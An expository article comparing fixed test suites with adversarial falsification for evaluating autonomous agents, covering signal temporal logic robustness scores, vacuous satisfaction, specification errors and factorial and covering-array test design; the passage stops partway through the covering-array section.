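# Fixed Test Suites and Adversarial Falsification in the Evaluation of Autonomous AI Agents

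## Fixed tests and searches for violations

Fixed test suites and adversarial falsification are two ways of testing an autonomous agent, a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to complete a task. A fixed test suite is a list of tests that the tester chooses before testing begins and runs unchanged on every agent. Adversarial falsification is a search for a run in which the agent breaks a stated requirement. The tester, usually with an optimization program, chooses each new test based on how the agent behaved in earlier runs.

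Engineers developed falsification for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars and aircraft. Language-model agents, which book flights or edit code by calling software tools, are mostly tested on fixed suites. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the average success rate over a set of tasks as the dominant way to evaluate these agents.

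### What a test consists of

One example agent drives a car through a simulated town. Another handles customer service for an online shop by reading a customer's messages, looking up orders and processing returns. The shop comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a fixed suite of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks for agents that use tools.

The system under test is the agent together with the environment or simulator it runs in, because requirements usually concern both. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that the test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians, which nobody could check by examining the vehicle alone. In the shop, the system includes the order database, the tools that read and change it, and a second language model that plays the customer.

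The initial condition is everything the tester sets before a run starts. For the car, this means the road layout, the weather and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. For the shop, it means the contents of the database, the policy document the agent must follow, and an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one of the retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the shop's policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. The customer's hidden instruction is to prefer whichever saves more money.

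Other things change during the run, such as a pedestrian's path, sensor noise or the customer's replies. These are inputs over time. The test space is the set of all initial conditions and inputs over time that the tester may choose, so setting its limits requires judging what could matter. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, argue that for a car that steers by its sensors, the tester should choose the surroundings and let the simulator generate the sensor readings. The readings depend on where the car has driven, so most readings that a tester picked freely would be impossible.

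The operating distribution describes how often each situation in the test space is expected to occur in real use. For example, a test space may include a child running out from behind a bus in fog at midnight, and the operating distribution specifies how rare that is. Testers build the distribution from expert knowledge or learn it from recorded data, but they may have little of either for a new product.

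A requirement is a statement that every run either satisfies or violates, and a failure is a run that violates it. The requirement covers the whole run, which for a language-model agent is the sequence of its messages and tool calls. Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one and by checking that the agent told the customer the necessary facts. They point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and still pass. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking such agents' procedures, contains a similar pair of runs. In one, the agent searches and reads files before answering, and in the other it gives the same answer without retrieving anything. A comparison of answers gives both runs the same mark. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,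 2026) gives the example of a rule that authentication must precede data access, which is a requirement about the order of steps rather than the end state.

### Choosing tests in advance or one at a time

A fixed suite makes agents comparable because they all face the same tests. Because those tests are reused, they also justify more careful preparation than a test meant for a single use. Yao and colleagues, for example, ran each retail task more than 40 times with one agent, then looked for ambiguous instructions in every task that the agent rarely or never completed.

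Falsification chooses each test in response to earlier results, so different systems no longer face the same list of tests. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a small example, a simulated vehicle with an automatic transmission. Its speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds of a 50-second run. The vehicle always starts at rest, so the tester controls only the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. Each test is a list of ten numbers, which set the throttle at seven evenly spaced times during the run and the brake at three. The simulator fills in the values between those times.

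The falsifier proposes ten numbers, the simulator runs them, and a monitor scores the run by its robustness, which measures by how much the run satisfied the requirement. Here robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. Suppose the falsifier tries full throttle at the first three points, no throttle afterwards, and no brake. The vehicle reaches at most 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and passes 120 shortly afterwards, so the run satisfies the requirement with a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the robustness falls to about −0.2. The falsifier has then found a counterexample, which is a test whose run violates the requirement.

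A pass/fail record would list the first of those runs as a pass, just like a run in which the vehicle never moved. The score of 0.4 shows how close the run came to a violation, so a search can try holding the throttle open a little longer. A fixed suite might happen to contain the violating test, but if it contains only the near miss, the procedure doesn't direct the tester to try similar tests. Random testing also ignores near misses, because it draws each test independently from a stated distribution.

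A search adapts its tests to the agent being evaluated, so different agents face different tests. The number of violations found in each is therefore a poor basis for ranking them.

### Three questions about failure

"Is the agent safe?" can mean any of three questions, which Corso and colleagues state formally. Here $x$ is a test, $f(x)$ is the run it produces, $\psi$ is the requirement, and $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the operating distribution.

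- Does any failure exist? The tester needs one $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. This is falsification, and $p$ plays no part in it.
- Which failure is most likely? Among all tests that produce a violation, the tester wants the one with the largest $p(x)$.
- How often does the agent fail? The tester wants the failure probability, $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \text{ violates } \psi\}]$, which is the share of runs that end in violation when tests occur as often as they would in real use.

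Searching for any violation, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. For example, a driving agent might fail in exactly 51 situations, one of which comes up in 10 of every million trips and each of the other 50 in 2 of every million. A search that stops at its first violation may return any of the 51. An analysis of the most likely failure returns the situation that comes up in 10 of every million trips. The total failure probability is 110 in a million, and repairing the most likely failure lowers it only to 100 in a million.

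Results from both methods can be mistaken for a measure of how reliable an agent is in real use. If a falsifier runs 100 tests and 30 end in a violation, this does not mean that the agent fails 30% of the time, because the falsifier was choosing tests likely to cause violations. The success rate on a fixed suite describes performance on the tasks in that suite, and it predicts performance in real use only to the extent that those tasks resemble the ones the agent will be given there.

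A language-model agent can succeed and fail at the same task under identical conditions. Yao and colleagues measured this by repeating tasks with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 that has long since been surpassed. It completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance that it completed a task on all of eight attempts was only about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and attempts were independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the agent succeeded almost every time on some tasks and about half the time or less on others. Whether such an agent fails depends on both the situation and chance, so a test it passes once may produce a counterexample when repeated.

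None of the three questions covers how severe a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent violates a constraint and, separately, how severe the violations are. They leave both measures out of their overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

### Why a counterexample outweighs any number of passes

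The claim "the agent never does this" covers every test in the test space, so a single violating run refutes it, regardless of the other results. A passing run confirms it only for the test that was run.

*Notes on Structured Programming*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), gives the classic illustration of the limits of testing. A machine at Dijkstra's university contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all $2^{54}$ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs and may miss entire classes of critical cases. Testers still repeat Dijkstra's conclusion that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that a program has none.

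The line is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on its ramifications, notes that testing every input is a proof when there are few enough to try them all. For example, testing a date function on every date within 10,000 years of today proves that it works in that range. This exception helps little with autonomous agents. The driving agent's test space is continuous, and the shop's includes everything a customer might write. Even for a short list of tasks, an agent that behaves differently from one run to the next would need more than one pass per task.

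The asymmetry also depends on the form of the requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish a safety property, which requires that some bad event never happens, from a liveness property, which requires that some good event eventually happens. A finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property such as "the car eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still arrive after the recording stops. If the requirement has a deadline, such as coming within 10 feet of the goal in the next 100 seconds, a run of 100 seconds is enough to check it. A single counterexample does not refute a statistical claim such as "fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs". For many machines no design can rule out every violation, so only statistical claims about them are worth testing.

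Confidence in an agent grows as it passes more tests, at a rate that can be calculated statistically when the tests come from the operating distribution. A search that finds no violation can also be informative. The program described in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) reports the run that came closest to a violation, which shows a designer where the safety margin is smallest.

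### Why testers treat the agent as a black box

Dijkstra drew a different lesson from the multiplier than most testers of agents have. He argued that if sampling cannot establish correctness, the only hope is to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and reason from its structure. Methods that do this are called white-box methods. The best known is formal verification, in which an engineer describes the system mathematically and then either finds a failure or proves that none exists.

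Formal verification is difficult for agents, and the difficulties begin with fairly simple systems. Abbas and colleagues note that for hybrid automata, a standard mathematical model of software controlling a physical process, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system ever enters a bad state. Their own transmission example, an earlier variant of the one above, has 69 blocks and only two continuous state variables, but the verification tools of the time could not handle its lookup tables and switching rules. Neural networks are even harder to verify. Engineers can prove properties of small ones by analysing their weights, as Corso and colleagues note, but the techniques do not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters, and the language models inside current agents are of that size.

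Testers often cannot inspect a system's internals. Yao and colleagues accessed all the models they tested through the providers' interfaces, and most of those providers kept the weights private. A black-box method requires only that testers can run the system and record what happens. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state and could influence it only through the seed of its random number generator. A company can allow such tests without disclosing its design. However, as Dijkstra noted, testing cannot prove that a system has no faults. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be in a system's safety when a search has found no failures.

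### Where the methods came from

Fixed suites come from software testing, where programmers have long rerun a list of cases after each change, and from the statistical design of experiments. Ronald Fisher developed experimental design for agricultural trials in the 1920s and set it out in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). Its central problem is how to choose a limited number of trials in advance to learn the most about several factors at once. Both fields also produced early forms of adaptive search. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson showed how chemists could use each round of experiments to choose the conditions for the next and move towards the best yield. In 1976 Webb Miller and David Spooner used numerical optimization to generate test data for programs.

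Falsification in its present form also needed a way to score a run against a requirement about time. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for such requirements, at first gave only a true or false result. In *Temporal Logic Verification Using Simulation*, Fainekos, Girard and Pappas (2006) replaced that result with a number that measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. They wanted to use this number in proofs. If a simulated run satisfies the requirement by some margin, every run that stays close enough to it also satisfies the requirement, so for some systems a finite number of simulations can cover all possible behaviour.

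The same number can also be used for the opposite purpose, to search for violations. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, by Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010), used it to guide a random walk through the space of inputs. The walk favoured inputs with smaller scores and so drifted towards violations. Abbas and colleagues extended the work and found that the guided walk could often falsify requirements that unguided random search could not easily falsify. Most later methods keep this loop, in which the scores guide the choice of the next test, but change the component that proposes that test. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model for this component.

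## Stating a requirement so that every run gets a score

A falsifier needs a score for every run, and the requirement determines how that score is calculated. Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. STL describes signals, which are measured quantities that change over time, such as speed or temperature. An STL formula is either true or false for a given run, and fixed rules also use the formula to give the run a score.

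### Writing the formula

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, which compares a signal with a limit, as in "speed ≤ 120". Any such comparison can take the form $h(x) \ge 0$; here $h$ is 120 minus the speed. The words "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine predicates as they do in ordinary logic. Temporal operators add the timing:

- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always", means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$. If an oven must stay at 180 degrees or more from minute 10 to minute 40, the formula is $\mathbf{G}_{[10,40]}(\text{temperature} \ge 180)$.
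- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually", means that $\varphi$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$. A kettle that must boil within five minutes has the formula $\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}(\text{temperature} \ge 100)$.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, "until", means that $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$, and that $\varphi_1$ holds from now until then. The formula $(\text{speed} \le 30)\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,60]}\,(\text{distance} \ge 200)$ requires a car to keep to 30 until it has driven the 200 metres of a school zone, and to get there within a minute. A car that stays parked violates it, although the everyday word "until" would let the car wait.

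Time bounds count from the moment at which the formula applies. For the outermost operator, that is the start of the run, but inside another operator the moment moves. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{speed} > 100 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}(\text{rpm} > 4000)\big),$$

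where rpm is the engine speed in revolutions per minute. Whenever the car is going faster than 100 during the first 30 seconds, the engine must stay above 4,000 rpm for the next 40. If the car is that fast at second 30, the engine matters up to second 70, so a 50-second run is too short to check the whole requirement.

A few patterns cover much of what testers need. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several that recur in robotics. "Whenever a request occurs, a response follows" is $\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{response})$. "From some point on, the condition always holds" is $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$, which suits a controller that has to settle. An ordering pattern states that one event does not happen until another has. The same pattern can require a language-model agent to authenticate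 a customer before it calls a tool that reads the account.

### From formula to score

The score of a formula, its robustness $\rho$, depends only on the scores of its parts. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the standard rules:

| Formula | Score at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ | $h(x(t))$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))$ |
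| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | minimum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | maximum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ | maximum over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ of $\min\big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\ \min_{t \le t'' \le t'} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\big)$ |

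"A and B" scores the minimum of its two parts' scores, because both parts must hold. "Always" is an "and" with one part for each moment, so it scores the minimum over those moments. The rule for "or" follows from the rules for "not" and "and". If A and B score $a$ and $b$, then "A or B", which means "not (not A and not B)", scores $-\min(-a, -b)$, which equals $\max(a, b)$. "Eventually" is an "or" with one part for each moment, so it scores the maximum. For "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", take each permitted moment for the switch to $\varphi_2$ and find the lowest among $\varphi_2$'s score at that moment and $\varphi_1$'s scores up to then. The requirement's score is the highest of these values.

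A run with a positive score always satisfies the formula, and one with a negative score always violates it. A run that scores zero could do either, because the scoring rules don't distinguish "less than" from "at most". *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) gives the example of a car that must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds. A run that peaks at 100 km/h in that time scores 20, and one that peaks at exactly 80 km/h scores 0.

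### The transmission requirement

The requirement on the simulated transmission, that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, becomes $\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120)$. The predicate scores $120 - \text{speed}(t)$ at each moment, and "always" takes the minimum:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20}\big(120 - \text{speed}(t)\big) = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20}\text{speed}(t).$$

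Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published two inputs, each with seven control points spaced 8.3 seconds apart. The input that closes the throttle after the third point scores +0.42, a near miss, and the one that keeps it fully open scores −0.21, a violation. The inputs are identical for almost 17 seconds, so the difference in score comes only from the throttle in the last three or so seconds of the window.

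The calculation also identifies the moment that decided the score, which a pass/fail record leaves out. In both runs that moment is second 20, so the car is still gaining speed when the window ends, and an input that produced more speed earlier would be worth trying. The score is a margin in units of speed, not a probability of failure or a measure of how far the throttle would have to change.

The near miss was also close in time, since a slightly longer window would have made it a violation. The rules in the table measure only the vertical distance to the limit, which researchers call space robustness. Time robustness measures how much earlier or later the signals could have changed without altering the verdict.

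### An if–then requirement by hand

Most requirements in industry have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that countermeasure follows", as Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, point out. One of their examples requires that the car is not going too slowly whenever the engine is turning fast:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{rpm} > 4000 \rightarrow \text{speed} > 20\big).$$

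"If A then B" is false only when A holds and B does not, so it means the same as "not A, or B". Its score is therefore the larger of $-a$ and $b$. Here that is the larger of $4000 - \text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed} - 20$ at each moment, and the score of the run is the smallest of those values. Suppose a simulator records these figures, at only five moments to keep the arithmetic short:

| Second | rpm | Speed | 4000 − rpm | Speed − 20 | Larger of the two |
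|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | −20 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3,900 | 15 | 100 | −5 | 100 |
| 10 | 4,200 | 28 | −200 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 3,500 | 60 | 500 | 40 | 500 |
| 30 | 2,500 | 70 | 1,500 | 50 | 1,500 |

The run's score of 8 comes from second 10, when the engine is above 4,000 rpm and the speed is 8 above its limit. If the engine had been at 4,100 rpm at second 5, the two values at that moment would have been −100 and −5. The run would then have scored −5, the larger of the two, and been a counterexample.

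### When one signal hides another

The score of 8 comes from second 10, where the speed would have to fall by more than a quarter to cause a violation. But at second 5, a rise of less than 3% in engine speed would have been enough. The calculation ranks second 5 as safer only because it compares 100 revolutions per minute with 8 units of speed as if the units were the same. If the tester recorded engine speed in thousands of revolutions, the value at second 5 would be 0.1, which would become the score of the whole run. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and note that switching from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour would make it worse, since the limit of 4,000 becomes 240,000.

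When conditions are joined with "and", the signal with the smaller numbers can hide the other. Suppose a car has four gears, and a tester adds a check to the transmission requirement that the gear number stays below 5. The check always passes, but its margin in fourth gear is only 1. Every run that reaches fourth gear without exceeding a speed of 119 then scores exactly 1, so the search cannot use the score to distinguish fast runs from slow ones.

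The direct remedy is to put the parts on a common scale. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a method that computes an effective range for each formula and rescales its score to between 0 and 1. Testers who use it have to treat a rescaled score of 0 with care, because it can also come from a run whose original score was exactly 0. Replacing minimum and maximum with other fixed operations is less promising. Zhang and colleagues point out that addition and multiplication, which other researchers had tried, have the same problem.

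Their own remedy is to score one part at a time, and only at moments when the other part is false, so the two parts are never compared. In the table, a search on the speed part looks only at moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm, which leaves second 10 and a score of 8. A search on the engine part looks only at moments when the speed is 20 or less, which leaves seconds 0 and 5 and a score of 100. If either score falls below zero, both parts are false at the same moment and the run is a counterexample.

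The program still has to decide which part to work on next. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The reward for each part is the fraction by which the search has lowered its score so far:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{highest score so far} - \text{latest score}}{\text{highest score so far}}.$$

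If the engine score has fallen from 100 to 40 and the speed score from 8 to 7, their gains are 0.6 and about 0.13. The engine part therefore gets more of the next runs, but the speed part still gets some in case it turns out better. Changing revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour multiplies 100 and 40 by the same factor, so the gain stays at 0.6. Zhang and colleagues tested this by multiplying one output of their models by factors from a hundredth to a thousand, and their method's performance hardly changed. The method assumes that each part is fairly easy to make false on its own. If the speed is almost never at 20 or less, the search for a high engine speed has no moments to score.

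The same rule works for formulas with many nested parts. At every "and" or "or", the program scores one chosen part and evaluates the others only as true or false. If another part of an "or" is true at some moment, that moment counts as infinitely safe. If another part of an "and" is false, the moment counts as an outright violation. The score has the correct sign whichever part the program chooses, but the choice greatly affects the search. In the gear example, scoring the gear check gives a value that never drops below 1, while scoring the speed gives one that keeps falling until the speed reaches 120. A program can try several choices and give more runs to those that make progress. No choice helps much when a violation requires several parts to fail together and each is hard to make fail.

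### Flat regions in the score

A search needs small changes in the input to produce changes in the score. When a signal moves in steps, as a gear or an on/off switch does, the score often stays the same. Akazaki and Hasuo give the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking, with a signal that is −1 before the airbag operates and 1 afterwards. Under the standard rules, an airbag that operates after 1 millisecond and one that operates after 9.99 milliseconds both score 1, so a search for a late airbag cannot use the score to detect that the second run was nearly a violation.

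Akazaki and Hasuo's remedy is to average over time. Their averaged version of "eventually" gives each moment in the 10 milliseconds a 1 if the airbag has operated by then and a 0 if it has not, and takes the mean. An airbag that operates after 1 millisecond is on for nine tenths of the window and scores 0.9, while one that operates at 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001. Positive and negative values could cancel out in such an average and give a violating run a positive score, so they keep separate scores for satisfaction and violation. On some of their benchmarks, mostly from the car industry, this rewriting made falsification several times faster, and on a few it exposed violations that had not been found using the original formula.

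Continuous signals can also produce flat regions, because the score for an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment. *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a simulated car whose adaptive cruise control follows another vehicle. The requirement was that the gap always stay larger than the minimum from which the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked. Ramezani and colleagues chose this over a plain ban on collisions because violations are much easier to find, but a violation means only that a crash had become possible.

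They varied two accelerations of the leading vehicle, the first between 0 and 3 metres per second squared and the later one between −3 and 0. With 20 values of each, they ran 400 simulations of 30 seconds and scored every run in two ways. The first score was the standard minimum. The second, the mean alternative robustness value, averages the margin over time if the run satisfies the requirement and otherwise keeps the ordinary negative score.

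The two scores had the same sign in all 400 runs, as they should, but they differed in the region where the leading vehicle accelerates hard and then barely brakes. The following car is limited to 30 metres per second, so the gap grows throughout the run and is smallest at the start. Every run starts with the same gap, so the standard score is the same across this region. The average still varied, because it rises as the vehicles draw further apart. This variation could matter to a search, since the violations lay nearby. When the leading vehicle accelerated at 3 and then braked at −3, the gap became too small after about 14 seconds and the cars crashed after about 22.

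Ramezani and colleagues show that the flat region exists and that averaging removes it, but they did not run a search with either score, so they did not measure how many simulations averaging would save. They also think the best score depends on the problem. Other candidates include the additive rules in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) and the replacements for minimum and maximum compared in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). A tester does not have to choose one in advance. Since the simulation takes most of the computation, Ramezani and colleagues suggest computing several scores from each run and letting the search use all of them.

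### Conditions that never arise

An if–then requirement is true of any run in which the "if" part never happens. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example: every request must eventually receive a grant. A run without requests satisfies this requirement, even if the system would have ignored one. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. In the engine example, a car that idles at 1,000 rpm for the whole run scores 3,000, the best score of any run so far, but provides no evidence about what happens at 4,000 rpm.

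In a fixed suite, vacuous runs, where the requirement's condition is never met, inflate the number of passes. They are less of a problem for a search when the condition depends on a continuous quantity such as engine speed, because lowering the score moves the engine towards 4,000 rpm. With a condition such as "the car is in fourth gear", the score may not guide the search towards meeting it.

Dokhanchi and colleagues describe a test that flags such runs. For each condition, a program writes a new formula stating that the condition never holds during the period in which it could affect the verdict. If the run satisfies the new formula, the run was vacuous. The program finds the period by adding up the time bounds of the surrounding operators. For example, a condition inside an "always" from second 4 to 6, itself inside an "always" from second 1 to 2, can affect the verdict from second 5 to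 second 8.

Avoiding vacuous runs altogether is better, and it is possible when the condition concerns only the inputs. Prabhu and Savaliya, in *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification*, consider requirements such as "after a short pulse on this input, the output must respond within a given time". The tester controls the program that generates the inputs and can make it put a pulse in every one, so the search scores only the response. This does not work for a condition on an output, such as the engine speed, because the tester cannot set outputs directly.

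### Checking that the formula matches the intention

A vacuous run can come from a sound formula, but sometimes the formula itself is at fault. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize requirements written in English. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and then stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote

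$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{speed} > 100 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} > 100)\big).$$

Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication holds there. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication holds at the start. A falsifier could use its whole budget on this formula without finding a violation, and the tester might take that as a good result.

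Programs can catch errors of this kind before any simulation. Dokhanchi and colleagues' program first checks whether a formula is always true or can never be true. It then looks for redundant parts joined by "and", and finally for parts that don't affect whether the formula is true. In "at some point within 10 seconds, either the speed is above 100 or it exceeds 80 within the following 10 seconds", the first alternative has no effect, because a speed above 100 is also above 80. To detect this, the program must take into account how the two limits are related, so it splits overlapping predicates into separate ranges beforehand.

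A formula can pass all these checks and still express the wrong requirement, and people often miss the error when they read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people. Each saw 30 pairs of a board position in a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer yes, no because some such plan would lose, or no because no plan could satisfy it. On average, participants got 45% right, while random guessing would give 33%. When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

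Most participants had little experience with formal methods, and those with more did somewhat better. Participants also had to reason about every plan that a formula allows, which is harder than translating the formula. Engineers who check their own requirements may therefore score higher than 45%. The tendency to accept faulty specifications is still the more dangerous one for a tester, because an overly permissive formula counts failures as passes.

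Language models can now translate English requirements into temporal logic, which makes formulas easier to write, but someone still has to check them. *ReasonSTL* (2026) includes automatic checks that each predicate uses the right signal, limit and direction of inequality. It also treats phrases such as "rises above" with caution, because they may describe a state, in which the speed is above 100, or an event, in which the speed crosses 100 from below. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that the model explain which part of the formula came from which part of the sentence, so that people without training in logic can compare them. Neither approach helps if the original sentence was wrong. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) addresses that case by translating through a series of revisions, in which the user learns what the complete formula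 means and corrects the requirement.

Testers can also try the formula on a few runs whose verdict they already know. A run in which the car drives at a steady 50 should fail the requirement that the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. The participant's formula gives that run +50, while the correct formula, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} > 100)$, gives it −50.

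## Designing a fixed test suite for coverage

A fixed suite can find failures only in the situations the tester thought to include, and the tester has to choose perhaps a few hundred tests from a test space that may hold billions. Statisticians and software testers have developed several methods for choosing them, each of which guarantees some form of coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests span the test space. Coverage depends on how the tester describes that space.

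### Factors and levels

The description lists the factors the tester will vary and the levels each factor can take. For the driving agent, weather could be a factor with the levels clear, rain and fog. For language-model agents, the agent's own settings are often factors too. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in high-energy physics, separates six factors that evaluations tend to mix up, including the task, the material the agent receives at the start, and the model with its settings.

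A suite provides no evidence about a factor that nobody listed. *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. A tester who had not thought of the truck's colour could have tested every combination of the listed factors without testing the one in the crash.

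Test designers have to divide continuous factors such as speed into ranges. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a braking system tested at one speed from each of four ranges, such as 30 to 80 km/h. One test per range is enough only if the result is the same for every speed in that range, an assumption called the uniformity hypothesis. If the brakes fail only between 60 and 65 km/h, a test at 35 km/h gives a misleading pass for the whole range.

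### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels, so it shows the effect of each factor and of every interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The number of runs is the product of the numbers of levels. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses four two-level factors with two three-level factors, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 runs of an agent. It runs each combination only once, so a surprising result for any one combination could be due to chance. Twelve two-level factors would need 4,096 runs, and ten factors with ten levels each would need ten billion, which would take about 317 years at one simulation per second.

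A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the full design. Suppose a tester wants to know how fog, night, a running pedestrian and a wet road affect the driving agent. The full design has 16 tests. A half-fraction has eight: every combination of the first three factors, with the road wet whenever an odd number of those three are present. Suppose also that the car hits the pedestrian only when it is both foggy and dark:

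| Test | Fog | Night | Runner | Wet road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | pass |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | pass |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes | pass |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | fail |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | pass |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | pass |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | pass |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | fail |

The car fails in two of the four foggy tests and none of the four clear ones, so fog raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points in this suite. Night has the same effect. The runner and the wet road have no effect, since one test in four fails with or without each one. A tester who started from a clear, dry day and changed one factor at a time would have seen no failures.

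Halving the number of tests makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Fog and night are both present or both absent in tests 1, 4, 5 and 8, and the same is true of the runner and the wet road, so the results cannot show which pair interacts. Statisticians call this confounding. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, lists the same three confounded pairings for a chemistry experiment with this design: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Here the tester can reasonably guess that fog and night interact, because neither the runner nor the wet road has any effect alone. One extra test with the runner and the wet road, but without fog or night, would strengthen that guess.

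*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses this half-fraction to find out which of four aids help a coding agent. It avoids one-factor-at-a-time tests for the same reason, that two aids might help only when used together. The eight combinations tested did not include the predicted best one, so the study ran that one as well.

### Covering arrays

A tester who mainly wants to find failures, and can work out their causes later, needs fewer tests. A covering array of strength $t$ is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any $t$ factors appears at least once. When $t = 2$, it is called a pairwise array.

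A pairwise array for four three-level factors can be built by hand. Number the levels 0, 1 and 2, and write down all nine combinations of the first two factors, $a$ and $b$. Then set the third factor to the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 3, and the fourth to the remainder of $a + 2b$. For the driving agent, this gives:

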